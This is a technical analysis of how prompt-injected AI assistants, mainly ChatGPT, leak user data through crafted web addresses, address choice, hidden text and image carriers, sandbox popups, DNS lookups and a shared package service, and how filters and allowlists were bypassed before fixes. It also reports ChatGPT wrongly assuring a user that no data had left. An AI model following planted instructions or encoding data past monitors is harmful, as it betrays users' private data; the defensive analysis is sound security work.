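None of these studies and disclosures reports a leak with Lockdown Mode on. The mode blocks or restricts the channels that the ChatGPT attacks used to send data out, but it does not clear memory. If a user turns it off for a single chat, memories from the locked-down period would presumably be available in that chat, including any planted instructions. A user who briefly needs live browsing can avoid this by using an unpersonalised temporary chat.

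## Web requests and cached pages

SpAIware and ZombieAgent both took data out of ChatGPT through ordinary web requests, one by loading an image and the other by opening links. A program must send a page's address to a server to fetch the page, so these actions also send information out, though people tend to think of them as reading. The server's operator sees the address, and websites commonly log it, as OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) points out.

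A web address contains a server's name followed by text that the server's owner can interpret in any way. If an attacker gets an agent to put private data in that text, the server receives the data when the address is requested, even if it returns an error. Images make this easier because the user's app loads them automatically when it displays a reply, whereas the user usually has to click a link. A search query also sends text to the search provider.

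Like the bill in Lampson's example, a request has to reach its recipient, or no page would come back.

### How much a choice can carry

If an agent may write any address it likes, the length of the address sets the limit. A hundred freely chosen letters and digits can hold about 517 bits, slightly more than the 512-bit encryption key in Millen's example. Defenders can restrict the agent to a fixed set of addresses, but the agent still chooses among them and the server's owner sees the choice. If the owner can tell N possible choices apart, one choice carries at most

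log<sub>2</sub> N bits.

Making no request counts as one of the N choices if the owner would notice that none arrived. Two choices give one bit, 36 choices (one for each letter and digit) give about 5.2 bits, and 4,096 give 12. Halving the list removes only one bit, so shortening it reduces the leak slowly.

Repetition matters more, because a series of k requests has N<sup>k</sup> possible sequences and so carries up to k × log<sub>2</sub> N bits. With 36 addresses, sending a six-digit login code takes four requests and sending the 512-bit key takes a hundred. Limiting the number of requests therefore helps. *Exfiltration of personal information from ChatGPT via prompt injection* (2024) describes an attack that could send only ten characters per prompt, because ChatGPT opened at most ten addresses each time. An attacker whose instructions persist in memory can wait for the next prompt to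 send more.

These figures are upper limits on the information the agent can send through its choice of addresses. A model that follows its planted instructions unreliably will send less. The timing of the requests can carry additional information, which the formula does not count.

### From image filters to exact addresses

Rehberger reported the image problem to OpenAI and Microsoft in early 2023. According to Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, Microsoft stopped Bing Chat from loading images that May by using a content security policy, which lists the places a web page may load material from. OpenAI did not release a fix until December, and its fix was less drastic. Willison (2023), in *OpenAI Begins Tackling ChatGPT Data Leak Vulnerability*, called it "a bit weird" because ChatGPT could still load outside images if they passed a separate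 safety check. Outsiders did not know the check's criteria, and Rehberger found ways around it. The macOS and iOS apps lacked the check, and SpAIware used that gap in 2024.

Even when images are blocked, data can leak through a link that the user clicks. In February 2024, a researcher found that a planted email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot collect data from the inbox and hide it in a link using characters the user could not see. Microsoft fixed this in July, according to *Trust No AI* (2024). Amazon dealt with a similar flaw in its Q for Business assistant by no longer making links clickable.

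EchoLeak, which the security company Aim found in Microsoft 365 Copilot in January 2025, defeated several filters at once. An email with hidden instructions could make Copilot put an organisation's private data into the address of an image, which the user's app then requested without a click. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, explain how each defence failed:

- A classifier that looked for planted instructions missed an email worded like normal business correspondence.
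- A filter removed outside links from Copilot's answers but did not recognise an alternative way of writing them.
- A content security policy blocked images from unknown servers but allowed a Microsoft Teams service that could itself fetch outside addresses, and so passed the data on.

Microsoft deployed a fix on its own servers in May 2025 and published the flaw as CVE-2025-32711 (its number in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities) on 11 June. It had no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw. Reddy and Gujral also mention later changes that strip embedded images and the overlooked type of link from outside content. Microsoft rated the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026).

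The Teams service shows that a list of approved sites is reliable only if the defender knows everything each site can do. Willison (2026) describes two other failures of this kind. Salesforce's list still included a domain whose registration had expired, so researchers bought it and received customer data there. Salesforce corrected the list in 2025 and restricted the links its agent could produce. The email assistant Superhuman allowed images from a Google domain that also hosts Google Forms, and a form can store whatever a request contains. Superhuman had fixed the flaw by the time it became public in January 2026.

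In all these cases, the user's own app or browser made the first request, so an employer might see it on the company network. The ShadowLeak attack instead sent its request from OpenAI's servers, and Radware's *ShadowLeak* (2025) notes that this would leave the victim's organisation with no traffic to monitor. The attack targeted deep research, ChatGPT's agent for long investigations, when a user had connected it to Gmail. The agent followed instructions hidden in an email, added private details to a web address and opened it. A simple version of the attack worked about half the time, and better wording raised the success rate considerably.

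Radware reported ShadowLeak in June 2025, and OpenAI fixed it in early August. Goodin explains that after the fix, ChatGPT would open addresses only exactly as it received them and refused to add anything to them. The agent could no longer compose a message, but it could still choose among addresses that someone else had composed.

ZombieAgent leaked data through the choice of which URL to open. The attacker's email supplied a set of complete URLs, one for each character, and ChatGPT spelled out the data by opening them in sequence. This complied with OpenAI's August fix because ChatGPT did not alter any URL. ShadowLeak could send a name and address in one request, while ZombieAgent needed one request per character, each carrying at most about 5.2 bits. The August fix had therefore greatly reduced the capacity of each request without closing the channel. OpenAI's next fix, on 16 December,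 stopped ChatGPT from opening a link found in an email unless the link appeared in a well-known public index or the user had typed it into the chat.

Anthropic made a similar mistake with Claude. Its fetch tool could open only exact addresses that the user had entered or a web search had returned, and links on pages it had already fetched. A hostile page could therefore supply the links that Claude chose from. Willison reported in July 2026 that Ayush Paul had used this gap to extract a user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic said it had already found the problem internally, and it stopped the tool from following links on fetched pages. Claude presumably can no longer follow links on legitimate websites this way either.

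The ChatGPT cases all predate Lockdown Mode, so the setting was not on in any of them. Lockdown Mode does not apply to products from Microsoft, Amazon, Salesforce, Superhuman or Anthropic.

### OpenAI's rule for addresses

OpenAI explained its own protection on 28 January 2026, about three weeks after Radware published ZombieAgent. OpenAI rejects a list of trusted sites as the main defence, partly because many legitimate sites redirect visitors elsewhere, so a check of only the first site can approve a request that ends up on an attacker's server. A strict list would also produce many false alarms, which OpenAI fears would train people to click through warnings.

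The rule instead applies to the exact address. Before an agent fetches an address automatically, software checks whether it has already been recorded by OpenAI's crawler, a program that discovers public web pages as a search engine does. If it has, the agent may proceed. Otherwise, the software tells the agent to try another site or shows the user a warning. The crawler has no access to users' conversations, accounts or personal data, so an address it has recorded is unlikely to contain something from a private conversation. An address that an agent has just composed from the user's data will normally fail the check.

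OpenAI claims only to prevent an agent from "quietly leaking user-specific data through the URL itself". It does not promise that a page is trustworthy or free of harmful instructions, or that browsing is safe in general.

The phrase "through the URL itself" matters because the rule does not stop an agent from signalling by which address it chooses. According to Embrace The Red, OpenAI acknowledges this in its technical paper on the safeguard, and Rehberger had described the idea in 2023. An attacker would need pages that the crawler has already indexed, but Rehberger points out that any fairly large website probably has 36, and that an attacker could use thousands. The attacker can prepare the list of pages in advance, and the rule guarantees only that this list does not depend on the victim's data.

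Rehberger suggests preventing the agent from requesting the same address twice in a session, or answering repeat requests from a cached copy. This would help when the agent has few addresses to choose from. With 36 addresses, it could reveal at most 36 bits per session if the requests arrived in an unpredictable order, because the attacker would learn only which addresses it had visited. If the attacker could see the order, the limit would be about 140 bits. Under either limit, the agent could leak a six-digit code in one session but not a whole 512-bit key. With thousands of addresses, it could leak thousands of bits even if the order were unpredictable. Rehberger had not tested whether OpenAI already applies such a restriction.

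In March, OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) named the safeguard Safe Url and described what users see. OpenAI says most attacks it knows of fail because the model refuses to cooperate. When the model does not refuse, Safe Url is meant to detect that information from the conversation is about to reach a third party. ChatGPT then either shows the user that information and asks for confirmation, or blocks the request. The safeguard also covers page visits and bookmarks in OpenAI's Atlas browser, and searches and page visits in deep research.

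Confirmation works best when the user can recognise the secret in the address. It would be less useful against a secret encoded in the choice among innocuous addresses, and if the crawler had already indexed them, the user would not normally see a warning at all. Each feature that makes requests also has to use the check, and Rehberger worries that some of OpenAI's developers may not know about it. The macOS and iOS apps, for example, went unprotected.

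### What a cache changes

With Lockdown Mode's cached browsing, the outside site receives nothing, whichever page ChatGPT chooses. The site's owner sees the same outcome for all N choices, and so learns log<sub>2</sub> 1 = 0 bits. This closes the gap left by the rule for addresses.

The result is zero only if outsiders have no other way to observe the choice. That depends on who fills the cache, when its pages refresh, and who can detect a request or a miss (a request for a page the cache does not hold). OpenAI's *Offline web search for ChatGPT workspaces*, a help page on the cached search that Lockdown Mode uses in organisations, covers some of these points.

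| Question | What OpenAI documents | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Who fills the cache? | The content comes from OpenAI's index and cache; the crawler behind its URL check has no access to conversations | Whether that crawler is the only source, or users' requests can also add pages |
| When does a page refresh? | There is no guaranteed schedule; site, crawl access, caching, popularity and other factors affect it | Whether popularity includes requests from ChatGPT users |
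| What happens on a miss? | ChatGPT cannot retrieve the page and may tell the user so | Whether a miss can prompt a later crawl |
| Who can observe a request? | In Lockdown Mode, no live request leaves OpenAI's network | Whether anyone outside could infer a request or a miss from later changes in the cache |

The word "popularity" is ambiguous. It may refer to links from other sites or to general web traffic, which a locked-down chat does not affect. If it includes ChatGPT's own requests, private activity could affect when the crawler next visits a site, and the site's owner can see those visits. One request among millions would probably make little difference, but OpenAI publishes too little for an outsider to calculate the channel's capacity or even establish that it exists.

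Outsiders may already be able to see part of what the cache contains. OpenAI's developer documentation, *Web search*, describes a setting that restricts searches to cached content. *OpenAI is quietly building a hidden cached index for ChatGPT Search*, by the search-marketing firm LLMrefs, reports that this setting can show whether a page is in the cache. The firm also found accurate answers about trending stories only hours after the events, which suggests that OpenAI refreshes popular material quickly. OpenAI has not confirmed these findings. Its help page on offline search does not cover the developer platform, so offline search and the developer platform may not share a cache.

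To use the cache as a storage channel, a locked-down chat would have to change what the cache holds as well as read it. According to OpenAI, when a page is not in the cache, ChatGPT fails to retrieve it and the user has to supply the material or use live search. This suggests that a locked-down chat cannot change the cache. A statement from OpenAI that requests from locked-down chats never affect crawling would confirm this.

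OpenAI's assurances also vary between documents. The February announcement states that no live requests leave OpenAI's network. The help page says only that offline search can "reduce the chance" that queries go to an outside search provider at the time of the request, depending on how the workspace is configured. The help page may be more cautious because organisations can have offline search without the rest of Lockdown Mode. Users cannot easily check which arrangement they have, since ChatGPT may not show that offline search is on.

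Amazon makes a firmer commitment for a comparable service on AWS, its cloud platform. AWS's *Web search* says that with live access off, retrieval relies entirely on the service's index and cache, and request data "does not leave the AWS boundary". Live access needs a separate permission, which Amazon's standard full-access policy does not include. On OpenAI's developer platform, live access is the default, and an older preview version of the search tool ignores the cache-only setting, so a developer using that version would still send live requests with the setting on.

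*Indexed Web Search* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that Codex originally offered cached and live search, and gained an "indexed" mode on 22 June. This mode is a compromise between the two. It sends live search queries but opens only pages that OpenAI's servers approve. The results are fresher than those from cached search, but the queries can again carry information out, and their safety depends on who receives them.

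Cached search also has practical drawbacks. OpenAI warns that it may miss new or obscure pages, and pages that require a login or rely heavily on scripts may be incomplete. It may not show when OpenAI saved a copy, so OpenAI advises against using it to prove what a page said at a particular time. Users can upload or paste the missing material, which avoids a live request but takes more work.

No one appears to have publicly reported a leak through cached browsing. This is only modestly reassuring, because Lockdown Mode is less than a year old and outsiders cannot inspect how OpenAI runs the cache. *Researchers Bypass ChatGPT Lockdown Mode to Exfiltrate Chats Without User Interaction* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that the bypass Check Point found with the mode on used HTML previews, not the cache.

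## Text formatting, generated images and page previews

An assistant that follows planted instructions could hide private data in its answers even if it makes no web requests. It could encode the data in text characters that the screen does not show, or in colour differences too small to see in a picture, so the answer would look ordinary. The data leaks only if someone other than the user then obtains the answer.

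### What can vary without a reader noticing

Organisations usually check whether an outgoing message is going to an approved destination and whether its text contains a recognisable secret, such as a password. Metere (2026), in *An Application-Layer Multi-Modal Covert-Channel Reference Monitor for LLM Agent Egress*, points out that a message with hidden data can pass both checks, and lists sixteen carriers already demonstrated. Metere calls most of them covert channels, while Millen would call them information hiding. The table covers the carriers in text and images.

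| Carrier | What varies | What a filter can do |
|---|---|---|
| Invisible characters | Codes that take up no space or control reading direction | Delete them, usually without loss |
| Lookalike letters | Letters from different alphabets with the same shape | Substitute the usual letter, usually without loss |
| Order of fields | The sequence of labelled entries in structured data | Sort them, without loss |
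| Spacing and punctuation | The number of spaces or repeated marks | Reduce them to a standard form, with some loss of formatting |
| Encoded blocks | Long strings that look random | Detect and delay or block them, along with some legitimate data |
| Word choice | Synonyms, contractions, active or passive voice | Rewrite the text, losing the original phrasing |
| Fine pixel values | The smallest steps of colour | Round them, with a slight loss of colour |
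| Order of images | The sequence of pictures in a batch | Impose a fixed order, losing any meaningful sequence |
| Brightness | The average brightness of each picture | Only limit how many levels it can take |

The order of fields shows why a filter can remove some carriers completely. Software that reads labelled entries such as "name" and "date" normally ignores their order, so an agent can arrange n of them in any of n! ways without changing the message. The order can therefore carry up to

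log<sub>2</sub> (n!) bits.

The order of ten fields can encode about 21.8 bits, slightly more than a six-digit login code needs. If a filter always sorts the fields alphabetically, their order carries no information, and the recipient's software still works as before.

Whether a filter loses information depends on the text. Metere treats invisible characters as having no legitimate use, which is nearly true of plain English. But Persian spelling uses an invisible character to separate letters within a word, and many emoji use another to join several symbols. A filter that swaps Cyrillic letters for Latin ones would damage a Russian message. Removing extra spaces is harmless in an email but can change what a Python program does. Metere's filter therefore applies its lossless steps from the first day and initially runs the others in a trial mode, to avoid disrupting a system already in use.

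Word choice is the hardest carrier to remove from text, because nearly every sentence has several acceptable wordings. In Metere's strongest step, a second model rephrases the whole message under a fixed instruction the attacker cannot change. This discards the first model's wording, but it would also spoil a quotation or a contract clause. Because the rephrasing is meant to preserve the meaning, it also preserves any information the first model put there. Metere concedes that an agent can always leak one bit by sending a message or staying silent.

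Images can hide much more data. A picture of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels stores three colour values for each pixel, and the two lowest bits of each value barely affect how the picture looks. These bits could hold about 786 kilobytes, over three quarters of the megabyte of documents in Millen's example. Metere's filter destroys data hidden in them by rounding each colour value to one of 64 levels instead of the usual 256. Clearing only the lowest bit would not stop an attacker who had read the filter's design and used the second-lowest bit.

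People need to see brightness, so a filter that gave every picture the same brightness would ruin many of them. The filter can instead round each picture's average brightness to one of L levels, which limits that carrier to log<sub>2</sub> L bits per picture. With eight levels, each picture could carry three bits, and a six-digit code would take seven pictures. In Metere's tests, brightness was the only carrier that the filter had to limit rather than remove.

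Data can also be encoded as audible tones, and Metere argues that no classifier can reliably distinguish these from real audio. The filter therefore alters every picture and recording unless the file has a digital signature from an approved program, such as a chart generator or a speech synthesiser. This exception avoids damaging legitimate media but relies on the programs that sign it. A signature identifies the program that made a chart but doesn't show that the agent had an innocent reason for requesting it.

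These filters have to sit between the agent and whoever receives its output. OpenAI does not mention such a filter among Lockdown Mode's restrictions, which limit ChatGPT's connections rather than the form of its replies.

### Who receives the answer

Hidden characters in a private chat reply are harmless while the reply stays there, because it goes to the user, who is entitled to the data in it. An outside attacker normally can't see the copy OpenAI holds or any records an organisation keeps for its administrators. In the Microsoft 365 Copilot flaw of 2024, invisible characters hid the stolen data, but the data reached the attacker only when the user clicked a link.

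| Output | Who sees it first | How an outsider could obtain it |
|---|---|---|
| Reply in a private chat | The user | The user copies it into a message or shares the conversation |
| Reply in a group conversation | Every participant | An outsider is already a participant |
| Shared conversation | Anyone who has the link | Someone passes on or publishes the link |
| Generated image | The user | The user sends or posts it |
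| Exported file | The user | The user sends it or saves it in a shared folder |
| Post made through an app | Everyone who can see it in the other service | An outsider is already in the audience |

In most of these cases, the user unknowingly delivers the hidden data, so the leak is slow and uncertain. The attacker has to wait for an answer containing the data to end up somewhere they can read it. A leak is much more likely when the user is writing to the attacker. If a planted instruction arrives by email and the user asks ChatGPT to draft a reply, the attacker receives the draft when the user sends it. Lockdown Mode may stop ChatGPT from sending the email, but it cannot stop the user from pasting the draft into an email and sending it.

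How a user passes on an answer affects which carriers survive. Copying and pasting usually preserves invisible characters, but a screenshot or a printed page loses them. Word choice survives all three methods. Many services compress uploaded pictures, which changes fine pixel values but leaves the overall brightness much the same.

An agent can post through an app without the user's help once an administrator has allowed the write action. OpenAI's advice to consider who can see a side effect therefore applies to hidden content as well as visible text. A colleague who checks the wording of a post before approving it would notice a password but not information hidden in a pattern of spaces.

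A shared conversation can have the largest audience. eWeek's *ChatGPT Share Links Abused Through Real OpenAI URLs* describes a campaign in which criminals used shared pages on ChatGPT's own website to display a fake outage notice and direct visitors to a harmful download. The company Push Security disclosed the campaign on 29 May. It shows that a shared page can bring an attacker's content to a user who trusts the address, although the campaign did not take data out of anyone's chat.

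Lockdown Mode probably leaves image generation on because a generated image comes from OpenAI, while loading a web image contacts an outside server. A hijacked model may also have limited control over the picture. If it only describes the picture to a separate image generator, it can ask for a dark or bright scene but can hardly set individual pixels.

The only published leak with Lockdown Mode on came from a feature that displays web pages inside the chat. Such a page can contain a program, and if that program can contact a server, it can send data out without a person having to carry it. Published accounts of the mode describe no leak through a generated image or through hidden characters in a reply.

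### The bypass of Lockdown Mode

ChatGPT can show HTML as a working page next to the code. OpenAI added these previews in February 2026, the month it announced Lockdown Mode. A preview may run JavaScript, and the code may come from a stranger, so ChatGPT displays it in a sandbox, an isolated area with restricted permissions. The sandbox kept the page from accessing ChatGPT's cookies, which can keep a user signed in, and ChatGPT asked the user before the page contacted an outside site.

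Alexey Bukhteyev, a researcher at Check Point, found that popup windows could bypass ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode. Duggan (2026), in *Check Point Bypassed ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode With a Popup*, attributes this to a mismatch between two layers of protection. ChatGPT intercepted the preview page's attempts to open a window and asked for approval, but the browser permissions OpenAI had set for the sandbox allowed popups and let them escape it. The interception did not cover a page nested inside the preview page, so the nested page could open a popup without approval. The popup's content then ran outside the sandbox, where Lockdown Mode's restrictions did not apply.

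The desktop app ChatGPT Classic was the most exposed. It uses Electron, a framework for building desktop programs with web technology, and the popup opened in the app without a click. In Check Point's demonstration, a malicious custom GPT (a version of ChatGPT with instructions written by a third party) sent the conversation to an outside server while the user talked to it. A planted prompt or a shared chat could also start an attack.

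Eli Smadja, Check Point's head of research, told The Hacker News that the flaw extended beyond the desktop app's Electron environment, and Duggan describes how it could deliver malware in ordinary browsers. Opening a shared chat could make a browser download a harmful file automatically, even if the user had no ChatGPT account. In the desktop app, the user had to click a link first. Check Point also showed that an attacker could sign the user out and present a false login page, or display a fake update notice in a window with ChatGPT's icon.

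On 18 September 2026, OpenAI told Check Point that it had removed both the permission for popups and the one that let them escape. Check Point retested the technique and found that it no longer worked. According to TechRadar's *AI security controls are only as strong as the wider application environment*, OpenAI made the change on its own servers, so users did not have to install anything. Check Point published its findings on 5 November.

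Check Point reported no criminal use of the flaw. Duggan notes that nobody outside OpenAI knows how long the flaw existed, because the preview feature dates from February but the permissions may have changed later. The number of people who had Lockdown Mode on during that time is also unknown. Some presumably chose the mode because their data was unusually sensitive.

The bypass also reveals a weakness in OpenAI's list of restrictions. In late October, OpenAI's help page still listed code from Canvas but did not mention HTML previews. Willison thinks previews are the latest version of what OpenAI used to call Canvas. If so, an administrator reading the list could not tell which restrictions applied to the renamed feature.

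### Account takeover through the same component

A week before Check Point's disclosure, the security company Parameter Labs described a different flaw in HTML previews. *Do the Math* (Goyal, 2026) reports that an attacker could publish a ChatGPT conversation and send someone the link. If the recipient opened it while signed in, the attacker's code could run with the recipient's access to ChatGPT. The code could list the recipient's conversations, read a private one and send its contents to an outside server. In one version the recipient had to click the preview button, and in another the preview opened automatically.

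The cause was an unsafe combination of the preview and a mathematics library that ChatGPT's main page loads when a conversation contains a graph. The library accepted messages without checking who had sent them, so the preview, which could not read the main page, could still change it by sending the library a message. ChatGPT's content security policy should still have stopped the attacker's code, but it allowed scripts from YouTube, and Parameter Labs found a way to choose the code that YouTube returned. Microsoft's approved list failed in a similar way in EchoLeak.

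OpenAI rated the report P1 (high severity) and fixed the flaw on 26 October. Parameter Labs published its account two days later. In *How We Took Over ChatGPT Accounts*, Willison (2026) calls OpenAI's $5,000 reward "a bit cheap" for such a serious vulnerability.

Check Point told The Hacker News that the two flaws were separate but in the same component. The flaw Check Point found let content escape from the preview into a new window and take the current conversation with it. The one Parameter Labs found let code enter ChatGPT's main page and use the victim's account, including conversations unrelated to the shared one. OpenAI had removed the popup permissions in September, but that did not fix the flaw Parameter Labs found in October.

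The takeover also worked without prompt injection, because the attacker's code requested the victim's data directly from ChatGPT's servers rather than through the victim's assistant. Published accounts do not report a test with Lockdown Mode on. The mode might have made little difference, since it mainly restricts what ChatGPT does for the user, and the attacker's code was acting as the user.

### A covert channel or a flaw?

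Analysts of trusted operating systems distinguished covert channels from faults in the code that enforces a policy. The popup in Check Point's case is better described as such a fault, although it was a covert channel under a broad definition. It made an ordinary connection to an outside server. The policy already covered such connections, but the software failed to apply it.

The popup opened without the user's approval, which OpenAI's design required even if the permissions were deliberate. OpenAI had allowed popups in the sandbox, perhaps so that links the user approved could open, and relied on other code to intercept the rest. It could close the route by removing two permissions, apparently with little effect on the preview feature.

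A covert channel in the narrower sense remains even when every component works as designed. Word choice is close to this, because an assistant that works perfectly must still choose its words. A defender cannot remove that choice with a patch, so they have to decide how much information it may carry, who may receive it, and whether the feature is worth the risk. Calculating the channel's capacity helps with this decision, since a leak of three bits per picture may be tolerable for some secrets.

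Capacity is of little help with a flaw like the popup, which could send a whole conversation at once. The defender needs to find the fault, fix it and look for the same mistake elsewhere. Check Point Research's other discovery, reported in *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (2026), is harder to classify because it was a hidden path out of the environment where ChatGPT runs code.

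The distinction also affects how defenders should build the sandbox. Before September, code that ChatGPT added to the preview page enforced the rule against popups, but it missed a case. After the fix, the browser's own permissions enforced the rule, including on pages nested inside the preview. OpenAI had moved enforcement to a part of the trusted computing base that the preview's author could not avoid so easily. Both versions were deterministic in OpenAI's sense, because neither relied on a model to judge whether a popup was safe.

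Customers can do less, since they cannot inspect the sandbox. Duggan advises organisations to record Lockdown Mode as a way to reduce risk, not as a guarantee, and to be careful with shared chats and custom GPTs from unknown authors. TechRadar reports that Check Point advises examining the applications, connectors and code environments around the model as well as the model itself. For OpenAI, this means checking every new display feature against Lockdown Mode before release, even those that seem unrelated to the network.

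## Code sandboxes, shared services and timing

ChatGPT often runs programs that the user never sees. If someone uploads a spreadsheet and asks for a chart, the model writes a short program, and OpenAI's software runs it and returns the chart. A model following planted instructions may write a hostile program, so OpenAI has to run every program where it cannot send data out.

### What a container still needs

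Trend Micro's *Unveiling AI Agent Vulnerabilities Part II* describes two kinds of isolation that ChatGPT has used. Code in Canvas ran inside the user's own browser, in a small virtual environment with restricted file access. Data analysis runs on a server in a container, a group of programs with its own files and view of the system. Containers on one machine normally share a kernel, which isolates them from each other. A ChatGPT conversation triggers a container launch, and software called Kubernetes manages the many containers running at once.

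A container enforces only the boundary its designers planned for. Embrace The Red's post *ChatGPT* explains that each user had a separate container, but all the custom GPTs one person used shared it. A GPT written by a stranger could therefore read or overwrite files the user had given to another GPT. OpenAI addressed this in May 2024.

Sealing a container completely would make it less useful, because much data analysis relies on packages, ready-made software that a program can install when needed. Willison (2026), in *What we learned today about this ChatGPT "container" environment*, reports experiments from January 2026 in which ChatGPT's container blocked all ordinary internet requests from the user's code but let package managers, the programs that install packages, fetch them through OpenAI's internal servers. A separate tool could download files from selected public addresses.

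Programs also refer to other computers by name, and the Domain Name System (DNS) translates each name into a numerical address. Even a program that contacts only an internal server may need this translation. Lockdown Mode turns off file downloads, but OpenAI's list of restrictions does not mention name lookup or package delivery, and Check Point found a leak through each.

### Name lookups

In the first case, a program in the container could not connect to an outside server, but it could still look up the server's name. Check Point Research reported on 30 March 2026 that such lookups could carry data out of a ChatGPT conversation.

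If the nearest DNS server does not have the answer to a lookup, the query passes through other servers until it reaches one that is responsible for the name. The name's owner can run that server and so see the query. As with a web address, whoever writes the name can put information in it, and that information reaches the owner even though the program never opens a connection to the owner's server.

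Check Point Research calls this path narrow. It was narrow compared with an ordinary internet connection, but much wider than the one ZombieAgent used. ZombieAgent could only choose among prepared addresses, which conveyed about 5.2 bits per request. A DNS name can be up to 253 characters long, more than enough for Millen's 512-bit key.

The attack began when the victim pasted a malicious prompt into a chat, after which every new message in the conversation could leak. Check Point Research points out that people routinely copy prompts from websites that promise better results, and that an attacker could present a strange-looking prompt as a trick for unlocking paid features. An attacker could also put the instructions in a custom GPT, so that the victim only had to use it. OpenAI does not let builders of custom GPTs read their users' conversations, but the flaw gave a dishonest builder a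 way around that rule.

Replies could travel back along the same path, and Check Point Research used this two-way channel to control the container's Linux system remotely, sending commands and receiving the results. The commands did not pass through the model, so its safety training and output checks had no effect on them.

OpenAI told Check Point Research that it had already found the underlying problem itself, and it finished deploying a fix on 20 February 2026. Check Point's *When AI Trust Breaks* reports no indication that anyone exploited the flaw. Neither account explains how the fix works. In principle, a container that needs only a few internal services could use a resolver (the server that answers its lookups) that resolves only those services' names and forwards no queries.

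The path was a covert channel in the sense used by analysts of operating systems, because the hijacked model deliberately sent the data, though Check Point Research calls it a side channel. It also fits the narrower meaning of "covert channel" better than the popup that bypassed Lockdown Mode. The popup got out because code meant to intercept it missed a case, whereas the DNS servers worked as designed. OpenAI's policy forbade the container to communicate with the outside, but data still left through DNS, a service that nobody regarded as communication.

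Check Point recommends that organisations add their own security, including network protection that detects covert transfers, and it sells such products. These products could inspect what employees type or upload. But a monitor on the customer's network would not have seen these lookups, because they started from OpenAI's servers, as ShadowLeak's web requests did.

### A false denial and a short summary

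Check Point Research demonstrated the leak with a custom GPT that posed as a personal doctor. A user described some symptoms and uploaded a PDF of laboratory results that included the patient's name. The GPT interpreted the results as usual, while the researchers' server received the patient's identity and the GPT's medical assessment.

The user then asked whether the uploaded data had gone anywhere. ChatGPT confidently answered that it had not and that the file was stored only in a secure internal location. Check Point Research attributes this behaviour to a mistaken assumption that the container could not send data out, which led the model not to treat the lookups as a transfer. The answer need not have been a deliberate lie, but it was just as useless to the user. A model can report a leak only if it has accurate information about its environment, and here even the vendor had overlooked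 the route in its design.

When a custom GPT sends data to another company through an approved connection, ChatGPT normally shows the user the destination and the data and asks for permission. Because of the same mistake, the lookups did not count as such a connection, so the user was not asked. This supports the case for safeguards that do not depend on the model's judgement, but it also shows their limit, because the deterministic block on direct connections worked and the data still got out through the lookups.

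In the demonstration, the attacker chose to send the server the name and the conclusion, not the PDF. These are short and arguably the most sensitive part. Check Point notes that a model's summaries and diagnoses can be more sensitive than the documents they come from, and the same would apply to a long contract or a set of accounts.

Condensing the data does not raise a channel's capacity, but it makes each bit worth more. On a channel of one bit per second, Millen's megabyte of documents takes about three months. A summary of a hundred characters, at eight bits each, takes a little over thirteen minutes. If the attacker only wants to know which of a thousand possible diagnoses a patient has, the answer needs

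log<sub>2</sub> 1,000 ≈ 10 bits,

or ten seconds. A defender who tolerates a slow channel because the files are large is assuming that the thief has to send the files.

Older hostile programs could also be selective. A Trojan horse could look for an encryption key if its author knew where the system kept keys and what they looked like. A language model can pick out the important sentence even in a document that the attacker has never seen and could not have described in advance. But the model's summary may be wrong, and the attacker has no original to check it against. That risk may be tolerable for blackmail or insider trading.

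### A package service that accounts shared

Check Point Research published its second disclosure, *The Shared Clipboard Inside the Sandbox*, on 8 September 2026. Alexey Bukhteyev, who also found the popup bypass, had discovered that containers belonging to different ChatGPT accounts could exchange data through the service that supplied their packages.

Divya (2026), in *ChatGPT Flaw Could Let Attackers Steal Gmail Data Across User Accounts*, explains that this OpenAI service kept copies of common packages so that containers could install them without contacting public websites. The service was thus part of the isolation. However, each container's credentials also let it attach text, called a property, to a stored item and read the properties that other containers had attached.

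This is a textbook storage channel. OpenAI had successfully blocked direct communication between different accounts' containers, but TechRadar's *A worrying ChatGPT bug let strangers read Gmail messages* quotes the researchers' finding that a container in a second account could read a property "moments later". The sender could split data too large for one property across several.

The channel worked in both directions, so the attacker could leave a command in the package service and collect the result there. The attacker still had to get the victim's ChatGPT to look for the command, and could do so with a malicious prompt, a shared conversation or a custom GPT, according to eSecurity Planet's *ChatGPT Flaw Let Attackers Secretly Hijack a Victim's AI Session* (2026). When the victim next sent an ordinary message, ChatGPT answered it normally and also carried out the hidden task.

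In Check Point's demonstration, ChatGPT's task was to fetch email from the victim's connected Gmail account. Its on-screen answer did not mention doing so. Divya reports that the only clue was a small label, "Talked to Gmail", which appeared after ChatGPT had read the mail. The attacker might also have reached Google Drive, Microsoft Teams, GitHub, uploaded files or earlier chats, depending on the victim's settings and connected apps.

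This is the published ChatGPT leak closest to Lampson's original problem. The attacker was another customer of the same shared system, rather than a stranger with a web server as in most of the others, and the receiving program ran in a container like the victim's. Lampson's 1973 list includes a temporary file that the service creates and the service's owner reads, and a property on a stored package served the same purpose here. Anyone can open a ChatGPT account, so an attacker could easily become a customer.

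The data also never had to leave OpenAI's network to reach the attacker's account. OpenAI's assurance that cached browsing sends no live request outside its network could therefore be true while such a channel was leaking data. Limiting outbound connections protects against outsiders, but customers also need to be isolated from one another.

OpenAI confirmed that it had retired the package server, and eSecurity Planet reports that the channel was already gone when Check Point completed its report. Divya concludes that isolating the code is not enough if the services behind it hold writable data that they do not separate by user, account or session. OpenAI could give every account its own package store, which would mean many copies of the same software, or keep one store and let containers only read from it. Containers need to install packages, not annotate them, so removing the permission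 to write properties would presumably have taken nothing useful away from users, which is true of few restrictions on agents.

Check Point warns that other companies' assistants may have the same weakness, according to TechRadar. eSecurity Planet suggests that users disconnect apps they do not need and choose ChatGPT's "Always ask" setting, which requires approval before a connected app acts. A user would probably notice and refuse a request to search Gmail in the middle of an unrelated question. But the setting adds interruptions and would not protect anything already in the conversation.

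### Was Lockdown Mode on?

Neither disclosure is known to have involved a test of Lockdown Mode. Check Point Research's account of the name lookups does not mention the mode, nor do the reports on the package service by Divya, TechRadar and eSecurity Planet. The test that The Hacker News covered in November did have the mode on, but it concerned HTML previews.

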